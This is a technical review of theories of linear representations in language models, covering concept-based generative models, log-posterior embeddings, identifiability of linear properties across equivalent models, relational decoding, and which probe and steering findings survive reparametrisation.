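In the model of Jiang and colleagues, each token corresponds to one combination of values for m yes-or-no concepts. A text fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The probability that a token comes next is the probability of its combination, given the concepts that the text fixes.

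"King" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". As in the proof of linear identifiability, the inner product of f(x) with g(queen) − g(king) is the log ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" given x. Suppose that, for every text that leaves gender open, the log ratio for each such pair equals the overall log odds of female to male. Then the unembedding differences for all these pairs have the same inner product with each such text's embedding, so they have the same projection onto the space that these embeddings span. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the projections are parallel, but their proof shows that they are equal. If the embeddings of texts that leave gender open span all d dimensions, the unembedding differences themselves are equal. This spanning requirement is a stricter version of the embedding half of the diversity condition, and the theorem requires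 no condition on the unembeddings.

If a concept depends directly on k others, a similar argument shows only that the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions.

The theorem has two weaknesses. If both genders are equally likely, the log odds are zero, so all the projections are zero and there is no direction to find. The assumption about log ratios is also stronger than it looks. Although Jiang and colleagues argue that it holds whenever the concepts are independent, a text that rules out royalty gives both "king" and "queen" a probability of zero. Their true ratio is then undefined, so for such texts the assumption is about how the model extrapolates rather than about the data.

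### What gradient descent adds

The projection ignores texts that settle the concept. If a text makes it certain that the next word is female, "king" has a probability of zero, and training keeps widening the gap between its logit and that of "queen". Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the loss. Let u1 be the embedding of a text that fixes only the concept, to "yes", and u0 the embedding of one that fixes it to "no". For a pair of tokens with unembedding difference v, the loss is

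exp(−u1·v) + exp(u0·v)

With the embeddings held fixed, this is the loss of a linear classifier that separates u1 from u0. A 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues shows that gradient descent turns the weight vector of such a classifier towards the direction with the widest margin. That direction depends only on u1 and u0, so the unembedding differences of all the pairs become parallel. (This requires that u1 and u0 do not point in the same direction, whereas the paper requires only that they differ.)

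If the embeddings are trained too, they align with the unembedding differences. The simplest case is the loss ℓ = exp(−u·v). With learning rate η, each step adds ηℓv to u and ηℓu to v, so it multiplies u + v by 1 + ηℓ and u − v by 1 − ηℓ. The sum grows without limit but the difference does not, so u and v end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues extend this to many pairs that share the same u1 and u0, assuming all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long. The unembedding differences then align with each other and with u1 − u0.

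This alignment depends on training and does not follow from the predictions. A linear change of coordinates that leaves the predictions unchanged keeps parallel unembedding differences parallel, but generally breaks their alignment with the embedding differences. The theorem also covers only one concept and one part of the loss, in the limit of infinite training.

### Why different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions

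Jiang and colleagues also prove that the unembedding difference for one concept is perpendicular to the change in the embedding when a text reveals an unrelated concept. For example, learning that a text is about chess does not change the odds of "queen" against "king" if topic and gender are unrelated. The embeddings before and after learning the topic therefore have the same inner product with g(queen) − g(king), so their difference is perpendicular to it. If each concept's embedding and unembedding differences also align, the unembedding differences for topic and gender are perpendicular to each other.

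The proof works even if the concepts are closely related. In this model, "king" and "queen" agree on everything except gender, so a text that allows both raises their probabilities by the same factor. The odds of one against the other are therefore the same in all such texts, however strongly gender depends on the topic. This explains why Jiang and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions in simulations whether or not the concepts depended on each other. Perpendicular directions therefore don't show that two concepts are unrelated.

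The model is far from real language because it cannot represent partial clues. In real text, a mention of a beard makes "king" more likely without ruling out "queen".

### Simulations and Llama 2

Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of concepts and trained models to predict a full combination of concepts from a partly hidden one. The embeddings and unembeddings were lookup tables, so no network architecture could favour linearity. The table gives average cosine similarities between difference vectors for the same concept, where 1 means the vectors are parallel.

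| Setting | Unembedding differences | Embedding differences | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, up to 50 patterns of hidden values | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations impossible | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations impossible | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to language, where many combinations of concepts have no token. In these rows, the unembedding differences stay nearly parallel, but the embedding differences do not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these models may need more training, or that the extra zero probabilities may disturb the alignment.

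The Llama-2-7B experiment used 27 concepts that Park and colleagues took from a dataset of word analogies, such as male to female and singular to plural. Unembedding differences for the same concept were partly aligned, and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The near-perpendicularity is weak evidence, because two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* similarly argues that the orthogonality reported in two papers by Park and colleagues occurs practically everywhere.

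The prediction that embeddings and unembeddings align is more distinctive. Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding differences between French sentences and their Spanish translations, then compared the result with the unembedding differences for all 27 concepts. Similarity was relatively high for French-Spanish and related language pairs and low for unrelated concepts. They also tested Winograd sentences, which come in pairs that differ by a word or two. The average cosine between embedding and unembedding differences was 0.042 for matching pairs, equivalent to an angle of about 88 degrees, and 0.011 for others. Jiang and colleagues call these partial alignments strong validation, but that is too generous because the theory predicts a cosine of 1.

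### A concept's value and the model's belief about it

Liu and colleagues drop the requirement that tokens reveal every concept. Let c be a full list of values for all the concepts. They assume that c produces the text x and the next token y independently:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c) p(y | c)

The concepts can depend on one another in any way, and several values of c can produce the same text. Concepts and text are both discrete. According to Liu and colleagues, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, by Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, instead models both as continuous.

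Since a text x may not determine the concepts c, Liu and colleagues relate the embedding f(x) to the posterior probabilities p(c | x). They claim that f(x) is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of these probabilities.

A concept's value differs from its log posterior. Suppose that one English sentence has log odds of 5 for English over French (a probability of 99.3%) and a longer one has log odds of 10 (99.995%). Both have the same value of "language", so a probe that recovers the value gives them the same score, while a probe that recovers the log odds gives the longer sentence twice the score. If the researcher's English direction recovers the log odds, a high score means strong evidence that the text is English, not that the text is "more English".

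### Deriving the log posterior

By Bayes' rule, any c with positive probability satisfies

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

The left side does not depend on c, so we can average the right side over c with any weights. Liu and colleagues use the weights p(c | y). Doing the same for the reference token y0 and subtracting cancels the softmax denominator:

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y0)) = Σ_c [p(c | y) − p(c | y0)] log p(c | x) + b_y − r_y(x)

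Here b_y collects the terms in log p(y | c) and does not depend on the text. The remainder is

r_y(x) = Σ_c p(c | y) log p(c | x, y) − Σ_c p(c | y0) log p(c | x, y0)

Stacking these equations for d tokens and inverting the matrix L of unembedding differences gives

f(x) = A log p(· | x) + b − L⁻ᵀ r(x)

where log p(· | x) lists the log posteriors of all possible c. So far nothing is approximate, provided that the probabilities are positive and the model predicts perfectly. Only the unembedding half of the diversity condition is necessary, because the argument never inverts a matrix of embeddings.

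A is usually not invertible, unlike the matrices in earlier theorems. With 27 yes-or-no concepts, c has about 134 million possible values, while an embedding has a few thousand entries. Even without the remainder, the embedding would be a linear summary of the posteriors, and one could not generally recover the posteriors from it.

### The remainder

To remove r(x), Liu and colleagues make three assumptions:

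- The text and the next token together almost determine c, whose most likely value has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to zero.
- The d + 1 chosen tokens have almost the same p(c | y). The total variation distance between any two (half the sum of the absolute differences) must be much smaller than 1/|log ε|.
- For every c, log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y0) differ by at most δ, which is also close to zero.

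The remainder is then at most about 2 × (total variation distance) × |log ε| + δ, which approaches zero. Unfortunately, so does everything else that depends on the text. Bayes' rule gives

log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y0) = log [p(y | c) / p(y0 | c)] − log [p(y | x) / p(y0 | x)]

The first term on the right does not involve x, so if the left side is within δ of zero for every text, the last term can vary by at most 2δ between texts. As δ shrinks, the relative probabilities of the chosen tokens stop depending on the text. The logs of these ratios determine f(x), so for fixed unembeddings, the approximation holds under these assumptions only because every text has nearly the same embedding.

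Liu and colleagues also state that the remainder is exactly zero when ε = 0. In that case p(c | x, y) is zero for all but one c, so the formula contains logarithms of zero. The formula makes sense only if each chosen token determines c on its own.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose there are two tokens, y0 and y1, and one yes-or-no concept that is present half the time. Token y1 has probability 0.9 if the concept is present and 0.1 if it is absent. Without the remainder, the formula makes the log probability ratio of y1 to y0 equal to 0.8 times the log odds of the concept.

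| Probability of the concept, given the text | Log odds of the concept | Log ratio without the remainder | True log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.68 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.53 | 2.19 |

The true log ratio cannot exceed log 9, or about 2.2, no matter how certain the concept becomes. The linear formula is accurate only when the text leaves the concept uncertain.

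The claim is exactly true if each of the d + 1 chosen tokens can arise from only one combination of concepts, c_y. Then p(y | x) = p(y | c_y) p(c_y | x), so log p(y | x) equals log p(c_y | x) plus a constant, and the embedding is linear in the log posteriors of those combinations. This condition brings back the assumption of Jiang and colleagues that tokens reveal the concepts, although only for d + 1 tokens, and it contradicts the requirement that the tokens have almost the same p(c | y). It is also implausible for real vocabularies. A distinctively French word, for example, reveals the language of a text but not its topic, tense and sentiment.

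### From combinations to single concepts

A probe for English needs the posterior of one concept, not of whole combinations. Liu and colleagues argue that when a text nearly determines c, the posterior factorises:

log p(c | x) ≈ log p(language | x) + log p(other concepts | x)

They prove that the KL divergence between the two sides' distributions is small, but a small divergence still allows large errors in the log-probabilities of rare combinations, as it does for rare outputs.

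If the concepts are independent given the text, the factorisation is exact. If the embedding is also linear in the log posteriors, changing only the language moves the embedding along one fixed direction, and a linear probe can recover the log odds of English.

*Concept Component Analysis*, a follow-up by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), states the approximation in terms of individual concepts. It drops the assumption about δ but requires the text alone to nearly determine every concept, which excludes texts like "The ruler of a kingdom is a". It still requires the chosen tokens to have almost the same posteriors, so the signal can again shrink with the error. The paper also acknowledges that separating the individual log posteriors is ill-posed without a further constraint such as sparsity.

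### Tests of the log-posterior claim

Liu and colleagues first simulated small networks of yes-or-no concepts. They trained a neural network to predict one hidden observation from the others, then used a linear classifier to predict the concepts from its last layer. With three concepts, accuracy rose with the number of observations, but more observations also make the concepts easier to decode from the raw data. With four to eight concepts, accuracy remained high across simulations with different numbers of links between concepts. Accuracy measures whether the classifier can recover a concept's value, so it does not test whether the embedding is linear in the log posterior.

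The experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models used the same 27 concepts as Jiang and colleagues. For each concept, the researchers computed the average difference between the embeddings of paired words and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of words apart. They then compared every average difference with every classifier's weight vector. As predicted, each difference aligned mainly with the weight vector for its own concept.

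The first version of the test used the same words to compute the differences and to train the classifiers. That is risky because even the longest list has only 228 word pairs, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 456 words, no matter how they are labeled. Liu and colleagues therefore added a control that used half the pairs for the differences and the other half for the classifiers. The alignment remained in this control but disappeared when they shuffled the labels. Eight further concepts, including good versus bad and authentic versus fake, gave similar results.

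These controls show that word pairs for a concept share a direction that generalises to new words, but not that the direction measures a log posterior. A classifier that separates two groups must score one higher on average, so its weight vector has a positive inner product with the difference between their means. Unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. The same pattern would therefore appear in any representation that separates the groups, whatever process generated the text.

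The check of the assumptions about the remainder is less convincing. To approximate the posterior, Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 27 concepts and rescaled the 27 probabilities to add up to one. At a reviewer's suggestion, they estimated ε by its 5% quantile, which was 0.7473. The paper describes this value as small, but the theorem requires ε to be close to zero. The largest estimate of total variation distance times |log ε| was 0.086, which was low because ε was large. With the same distance of 0.294 and an ε of 0.001, the product would be about 2.

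### Using probes to evaluate sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, in the hope that each vector represents a single concept. This is difficult to check without knowing the true concepts, so Liu and colleagues propose supervised probes as a reference. If the embedding is linear in the log posteriors and a dictionary feature represents one concept, the feature's activation should track the output of the probe for that concept.

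They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the last hidden layer of Pythia models, each with 32,768 features. The top-k and batch top-k versions limit how many features are active. The p-annealing version penalises activity in a way that changes during training, and their own structured version adds a component that encourages features to vary together. For each of the 27 concepts, they found the feature that correlated best with the probe. The table gives the average of these correlations.

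| Model | Top-k | Batch top-k | p-annealing | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.697 | 0.686 | 0.742 | 0.752 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.771 |

The ranking is useful to anyone who wants features that behave like these probes, and it does not depend on the theorem. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. The pronoun-to-possessive concept has only four word pairs, and its correlations reach 0.995. With 32,768 features to choose from, some will match eight words closely by chance. The paper also describes comparing exponentiated activations with probabilities, but its appendix uses the probes' logits, which are on a logarithmic scale.

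### From the assumed source to real models

The two theories differ in their assumptions and in what they would recover.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Yes or no | Any finite number of values |
| Link to text | Each token reveals every concept | Several combinations can give the same text |
| Diversity condition | Embeddings of texts that leave the concept open, for the full log-odds result | Unembedding differences |
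| Training dynamics | Needed for alignment and perpendicular directions | Not needed |
| What is linear | The change in a concept's value | The log posterior, or belief |

The difference between value and belief arises partly because the theories describe different vectors. In the first theory, a token has definite values for all its concepts, so its unembedding can encode those values. But a text usually leaves some concept values undetermined, so its embedding has to encode probabilities. Unembedding differences can therefore be parallel even when a probe measures belief.

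Neither theory shows that human concepts produced the text. Any joint distribution of texts and next tokens fits the formula of Liu and colleagues if we let c be the text itself, and their proof doesn't use the assumption that people can interpret c. Since c must also carry everything in the text that helps predict the next token, it would have to include spelling, formatting and half-finished quotations as well as sentiment and topic. Jiang and colleagues do restrict the distribution. They assume that a text can shift the odds of "queen" against "king" only if it also settles gender, which is false of ordinary language.

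Successful probes are therefore weak evidence for either model. The researchers chose the concepts in advance and mostly tested word pairs with clear grammatical or semantic differences. Probes can succeed on such pairs for many reasons, including simple differences in which words tend to follow. The theories also don't predict which concepts real language models will fail to encode linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* studies one possible influence that both theories omit, the frequency of the relevant facts in the training data.

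A better test of the log-posterior claim would train a model on artificial text with known probabilities, collect contexts in which a concept's probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, and plot the probe's score against the true log odds. A straight line would favour the claim, while a curve that levels off at both ends would suggest that the remainder is not negligible. For the English direction, short passages that mix French and English words would be more informative than long passages in one language, because almost any useful probe can identify the language of a long passage.

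## Judging which linear properties all equivalent models share

Marconato and colleagues determine whether a linear property of one language model must hold in every model with the same predictions, without assuming any latent variables. They define each property in terms of embeddings, unembeddings and strings of text, then check whether it holds after every change that preserves the predictions. If the diversity condition holds, the only such changes to the embeddings of a d-dimensional model are invertible linear maps. If it fails, extended linear equivalence also permits arbitrary changes outside M and N, the subspaces containing the parts of the embeddings and unembedding differences that affect predictions.

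### Parallel differences

Two vectors are parallel if one is a nonzero multiple of the other, and parallel in N if their projections onto N are parallel. For example, g("easiest") − g("easy") might be β times g("luckiest") − g("lucky"), for some nonzero β.

A lemma translates this into probabilities. The two differences are parallel in N if and only if there is a nonzero β such that, for every text s,

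log [ p(easiest | s) / p(easy | s) ] = β log [ p(luckiest | s) / p(lucky | s) ]

To prove this, let u be the first difference and v the second. The two log ratios are f(s)·u and f(s)·v, which depend only on the parts of u and v in N. So if P_N u = β P_N v, the log ratios are proportional.

Conversely, suppose the log ratios are proportional. Then f(s)·(u − βv) = 0 for every text s, so u − βv is perpendicular to F, the span of the embeddings. N is the projection of F onto G, the span of the unembedding differences. Since u − βv lies in G, projecting a vector in F onto G doesn't change its inner product with u − βv, which is zero. So u − βv is perpendicular to N, and P_N u = β P_N v.

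The probabilities in this table are made up:

| Text so far | easy | easiest | lucky | luckiest | Log ratio, easiest to easy | Log ratio, luckiest to lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of all the puzzles, this was the" | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| "The exam turned out to be very" | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −2.30 |
| "Of everyone who entered, she was the" | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

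The first log ratio is always twice the second, so β = 2, even though "easy" is far more likely than "lucky" after the first two texts and less likely after the third. If "luckiest" had a probability of 0.08 in the last row, β would have to be 1 there and 2 elsewhere, so the differences could not be parallel.

Checking three texts is enough only if their embeddings span F. Log ratios are linear in the embedding, so if they are proportional on texts whose embeddings span F, they are proportional on all texts. For the smallest GPT-2, 768 well-chosen texts would be enough.

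Exact proportionality is a lot to ask of real language. The two log ratios must be zero after exactly the same texts, and there is no room for a constant offset. If "luckiest" were rarer than the formula predicts by the same factor everywhere, the differences would not be parallel. (In a model with output biases, the biases can absorb such a factor, and the rest of the vectors can still be parallel.)

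The lemma's condition involves only probabilities, and all models with the same predictions have the same log ratios. The differences are therefore parallel in N either in all of these models or in none, with the same β. If the diversity condition holds, N is the whole space, so the restriction to N is unnecessary.

Parallelism can fail outside N. Suppose every embedding has the form (a, b, 0). The differences for "easy" and "lucky" might be (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) in one model, which are parallel, and (2, 0, 7) and (1, 0, −3) in another, which are not. Both models make the same predictions because the third entry is always multiplied by zero.

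### Appending a query

Relational linearity concerns what happens when a question follows a text. Let s be the text "All roads lead to Rome", let q be the query "What is the written language?", and write sq for the text followed by the query. The expected reply is "English". A model linearly represents q on a subspace Γ if there are a matrix Q and a vector t such that, for every text s,

P_Γ f(sq) = P_Γ (Q f(s) + t)

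Appending the query applies an affine map (a linear map plus a fixed shift) to the embedding. The researcher chooses Γ to contain the unembedding differences between the replies of interest. For a yes-or-no query, Γ can be the line spanned by g("yes") − g("no").

This property is surprising. The model uses f(s) to predict the token after "Rome", which is probably a full stop, but if the query is linear, the same vector also determines the relative probabilities of "English" and "Italian" as answers to a question that nobody has asked yet.

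In a transformer, f(s) doesn't cause those answers. The network doesn't compute f(sq) from f(s), because later positions read vectors from earlier layers, never from the final layer. Relational linearity is a relation between two outputs of the network, not a step in its computation.

The property can also hold trivially. If the query is an instruction to reply "42" whatever came before, and the model does so, then Q can be zero, leaving only t.

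### Subspaces, probes and steering

Marconato and colleagues define three more properties in terms of queries. For a yes-or-no query that a model represents linearly, let w = Qᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")). Then

log [ p(yes | sq) / p(no | sq) ] = w·f(s) + constant

If the query is "Is the text written in English?", w is an English direction like the one the researcher found, except that it tracks the model's answer rather than the text's actual language.

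**Linear subspaces.** A model linearly represents a subspace relative to q if, for every pair of tokens y1 and y2 whose unembedding difference lies in the subspace, there is a vector γ such that, for every text s,

f(s)·(g(y1) − g(y2)) = γ·(f(sq) − t)

For example, the log probability ratio of "Rome" to "Roma" as the next word might match that of "English" to "Italian" as the reply to "Is this written in English or Italian?", up to scale and a constant. The match would fail in an English football report, because "Roma" is the likely word after "AS" in either language. Relational linearity implies this property for the subspace Γ_q, which contains every vector Qᵀγ with γ in Γ, if Γ_q lies in G.

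**Linear probing.** A linear probe followed by a softmax must give exactly the model's probabilities for the chosen replies after sq, rescaled to add up to one. This is stricter than the usual test, in which a probe only has to put most texts on the right side of a boundary. The target is again the model's own answer, so if the model mistakes Dutch for English, the probe must do the same. If the query is linear, such a probe exists, with weight vector Qᵀg(y) and bias t·g(y) for each reply y. The converse also holds if Γ contains only the differences between the vectors g(y) of those replies and weighted sums of those differences. Probing and relational linearity are then the same property.

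In **linear steering**, adding a vector v to f(s) should change the answer to one query without changing the answers to others. In the motivating example, v is the average difference between Italian and English embeddings, and adding it to the embedding of "The king sits on the" changes the next word from "throne" to "trono". Given yes-or-no queries with directions w0, w1 and w2, changing only the answer to the first requires v to have a nonzero inner product with w0 and a zero one with w1 and w2.

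A vector v that is perpendicular to all the other directions but not to w0 exists exactly when w0 is not a weighted sum of those directions. The paper's condition, read literally, only rules out a w0 parallel to one of the others, which is too weak. For example, if w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (0, 1) and w0 = (1, 1), no two are parallel, but w0 = w1 + w2, so any vector perpendicular to w1 and w2 is also perpendicular to w0.

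This kind of steering is also partly hypothetical, because changing f(s) changes the next word but cannot change the reply to a later query. Later positions do not take f(s) as input, so researchers who want to influence later answers have to intervene at earlier layers.

### The all-or-none theorem

Suppose that two models have the same dimension and predictions and meet the diversity condition, so that f′(x) = A f(x) for every text. If the first model represents q linearly on the whole space, then

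f′(sq) = A(Q f(s) + t) = (AQA⁻¹) f′(s) + At

The second model therefore represents q linearly too, with AQA⁻¹ in place of Q and At in place of t. If the first model has this property only on a smaller subspace Γ, the second has it on the subspace A⁻ᵀΓ. The argument also works in reverse, so a query is linear in both models or in neither.

The calculation is useful even when a query is only roughly linear. Any affine map for the first model, however inaccurate, can be converted to one for the second model that gives exactly the same log ratios between replies, and therefore the same errors on the same texts. The best affine maps for equivalent models therefore pick the right reply equally often.

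Without the diversity condition, the theorem also requires that Γ lie in N and Γ_q lie in M. Γ_q contains the directions of f(s) that the affine map uses. If some of these directions lie outside M, an equivalent model may distort them so much that they cannot be recovered.

For example, take the three-dimensional model with embeddings (a, b, c) in which c has no effect on the predictions, and the bent model that replaces c with c². Suppose that in the original model, the first coordinate of f(sq) always equals the third coordinate of f(s). The query is then linear, because Q only has to copy one coordinate. In the bent model, two texts with c = 1 and c = −1 can have the same embedding, while their embeddings after the query have first coordinates of 1 and −1. No function of f′(s) can give both values, so the query is not linear in the bent model, even though the two models make identical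 predictions for every text, with or without the query.

Equivalent models also share the linear probing property, because it follows from relational linearity. A direct argument is that the replies have the same probabilities in both models and a converted probe gives the same scores. Equivalent models that meet the diversity condition share the steering property too, since a converted steering vector has the same inner products with the converted directions as the original vector has with the original directions.

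### What the theorem leaves unexplained

These results translate a property of vectors into a property of predicted text. The differences for "easy" and "lucky" are parallel in N when the model's odds of the superlative rise and fall together for the two words. A model that predicts English well will have this pattern if English has it. Jiang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tried to explain why English would have it by modelling how concepts produce text. Marconato and colleagues take no position on that question.

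The theorem also cannot explain on its own why unrelated language models show similar patterns. GPT-2 and Llama make different predictions, so the theorem allows one to have a linear property that the other lacks. If both have it, the most likely reason is that both learned the same regularity from their training text. The theorem allows a linear property to hold in all equivalent models or in none, so only experiments can show which queries are linear.

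### Which relations are linear in practice

Most of the evidence concerns factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The modern work starts with *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Hernandez and colleagues. They take h, the vector at the last token of the subject ("France") in a middle layer, and approximate r, the computation that leads from it to the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The approximation uses a few example subjects with vectors h_i:

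r(h) ≈ average of r(h_i) + k × average of J_i(h − h_i)

J_i is the Jacobian of r at h_i, and k is a scaling factor. With k = 1, the first average tends to dominate, and the formula gives much the same object for every subject. A larger k gives more weight to the differences between subjects.

Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same top token as the model. Causality is how often researchers can use the map to edit a subject's vector so that the model gives another subject's object. For example, an edit might make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

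Results vary widely between relations. The map worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for less than 30% of stars and their constellations. For companies and their chief executives, none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness, although the model, GPT-J, correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The model evidently stores this information but retrieves it nonlinearly.

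These experiments start from a middle layer, so they do not test the all-or-none theorem, which is about the last layer. Lee and colleagues warn against using such theorems to justify claims about earlier layers.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links the differences between relations to the training data. It covers OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The researchers fitted a linear map for each of 24 factual relations and counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in training. For the OLMo models, they searched the training batches, about 2 trillion tokens, and repeated the analysis at eight points during training. They excluded a 25th relation, between landmarks and continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

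Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object. Above a certain average count, relations had a mean causality of over 0.9:

| Model | Average number of joint occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The point in training at which a relation passed the threshold made no difference. After only 41 billion tokens, relations with high enough counts usually already had good linear maps. Both OLMo models learned from the same corpus, Dolma, so the data alone do not determine which relations are linear. The smaller model may need more exposure, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

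Models also tend to know frequent facts best, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of frequency. Causality correlated almost as strongly with accuracy (0.74 in OLMo-7B) as with joint occurrences. Stars and constellations were an exception, since OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time but causality was only 44%. They occurred together only about 21 times on average, so a model can learn a rare relation well without representing it linearly. The study didn't change the training data to test whether a relation became linear, so the thresholds help predict linearity but don't show that frequency causes it.

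The quality of the linear maps can also predict training-data frequency. A regression on the quality of the maps in OLMo-7B estimated how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression on OLMo-7B's probabilities and accuracy alone. But for joint occurrences, estimates from the maps were little better than guessing the average, even though joint occurrences had the stronger correlation with causality.

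Linearity may depend less on the relation than on the subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. They then tried to predict faithfulness without using the relations. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", applied an average Jacobian computed from other subjects of the same type, and recorded how highly the resulting scores ranked the model's answer to the factual question. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, or 0.78 after adjusting for the number of subjects per answer and how common the answer tokens were.

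This suggests that a relation is linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. It fits the frequency results, since facts that often appear alongside a subject are likely to become prominent in its vector. The number of possible answers also matters. Faithfulness for the gender of a name was 29 percentage points higher than the ranking predicted, presumably because there are only two possible answers. For a person's university, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A linear map can score well on such a relation while carrying almost no information about the subject, as with the query whose answer is always "42".

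In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested the definition of Marconato and colleagues more directly. They trained a probe to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own predictions, rather than approximating the network with Jacobians. On four datasets, relational linearity varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the query. KL divergence gives little weight to rare replies, so a good score does not show that the log ratios of all replies are linear in the embedding.

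Marconato and colleagues call two queries paraphrases for a model if the log ratios between their corresponding replies are proportional across all texts. At the last layer, two such queries are either both linear for those replies or both nonlinear. So if rewording a question about language makes it nonlinear at that layer, the two versions are not paraphrases for the model in this strict sense, even if it usually gives the same answer to both.

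## Judging claims about angles, lengths and single directions

The same queries are linear in all models that make the same predictions and meet the diversity condition, but the angles between vectors can differ. In the two-dimensional example, the first model's unembedding differences from y0 are (1, 0) for y1 and (0, 1) for y2, which are perpendicular. In the second model, they are (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). The cosine of the angle between these is −0.5/0.707, or about −0.71, so they are 135 degrees apart, even though both models give the same probabilities. An invertible matrix can map any two vectors that aren't multiples of each other to any other such pair, so the angle between the two differences can be anything strictly between 0 and 180 degrees in an equivalent model.

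Angles between the unembeddings themselves are even less constrained, because adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the softmax output unchanged. In the first model, adding (10, 10) to every unembedding changes those of y1 and y2 from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (11, 10) and (10, 11), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995.

### Which findings survive which maps

Yao and colleagues audited the quantities that interpretability researchers commonly report and recorded the largest family of maps that preserves each one. The table gives a selection. All three families also allow shifts.

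| Maps that preserve the finding | Findings |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Exact rank; whether one subspace contains another; canonical correlations; whether a linear probe can decode a concept |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Cosines between directions; leading principal components; effective rank; nearest neighbours; CKA |
| Rotations and reflections only | Norms and distances; the size of a steering vector; the reconstruction error of an autoencoder |

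The linear ambiguity allows any invertible map, so the predictions determine only the findings in the top row. Findings in the lower rows, such as which texts are nearest neighbours, can change under such a map. Suppose three texts have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.2) in the first model. The second text is closest to the first, at a distance of 1. The matrix A from the example, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), moves the second text to (2, 0) and the third to (1.2, 1.2). Their distances from the first text are now 2 and about 1.7, so the third text is closest.

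A measurement can easily require stronger identifiability than researchers realize. Exact rank is unchanged by any invertible linear map, but researchers usually count the singular values above some threshold. If the threshold is a fraction of the largest singular value, the count is guaranteed to stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. If the threshold is a fixed number, uniform scaling can change the count too. An analysis with several steps is usually subject to the restrictions of its strictest step. For instance, computing the difference between the average English and French embeddings doesn't require angles, but comparing that difference with another direction by cosine does.

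Steering coefficients are not comparable across models, because the displacement also depends on the length of the vector being multiplied. At the last layer, one can instead report how much the intervention changes the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities, which is the same in every equivalent model.

### Probes and steering vectors

Although a probe and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, they are different kinds of object, because a probe transforms by A⁻ᵀ and a steering vector by A. If both are (1, 0) in the first model, the probe becomes (0.5, −0.5) in the second and the steering vector becomes (2, 0), so they are then 45 degrees apart.

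Researchers often train a probe and then steer with its weights. This can have different effects on two models that were indistinguishable before the intervention. In the first model, adding the probe (1, 0) to an embedding raises the logit of y1 by 1 and leaves the other two logits unchanged. In the second model, adding the probe (0.5, −0.5) raises the logit of y1 by 0.5 and lowers that of y2 by 0.5.

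Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into steering vectors consistently across all equivalent models is the one that always returns zero. For example, the two-dimensional probe (1, 0) reads off the first coordinate. Any matrix A whose first row is (1, 0) leaves this probe unchanged, so it must also leave the rule's steering vector unchanged. Such a matrix sends (v1, v2) to (v1, s·v1 + t·v2), where s can be any number and t any number except zero. Only the zero vector stays the same for every choice of s and t.

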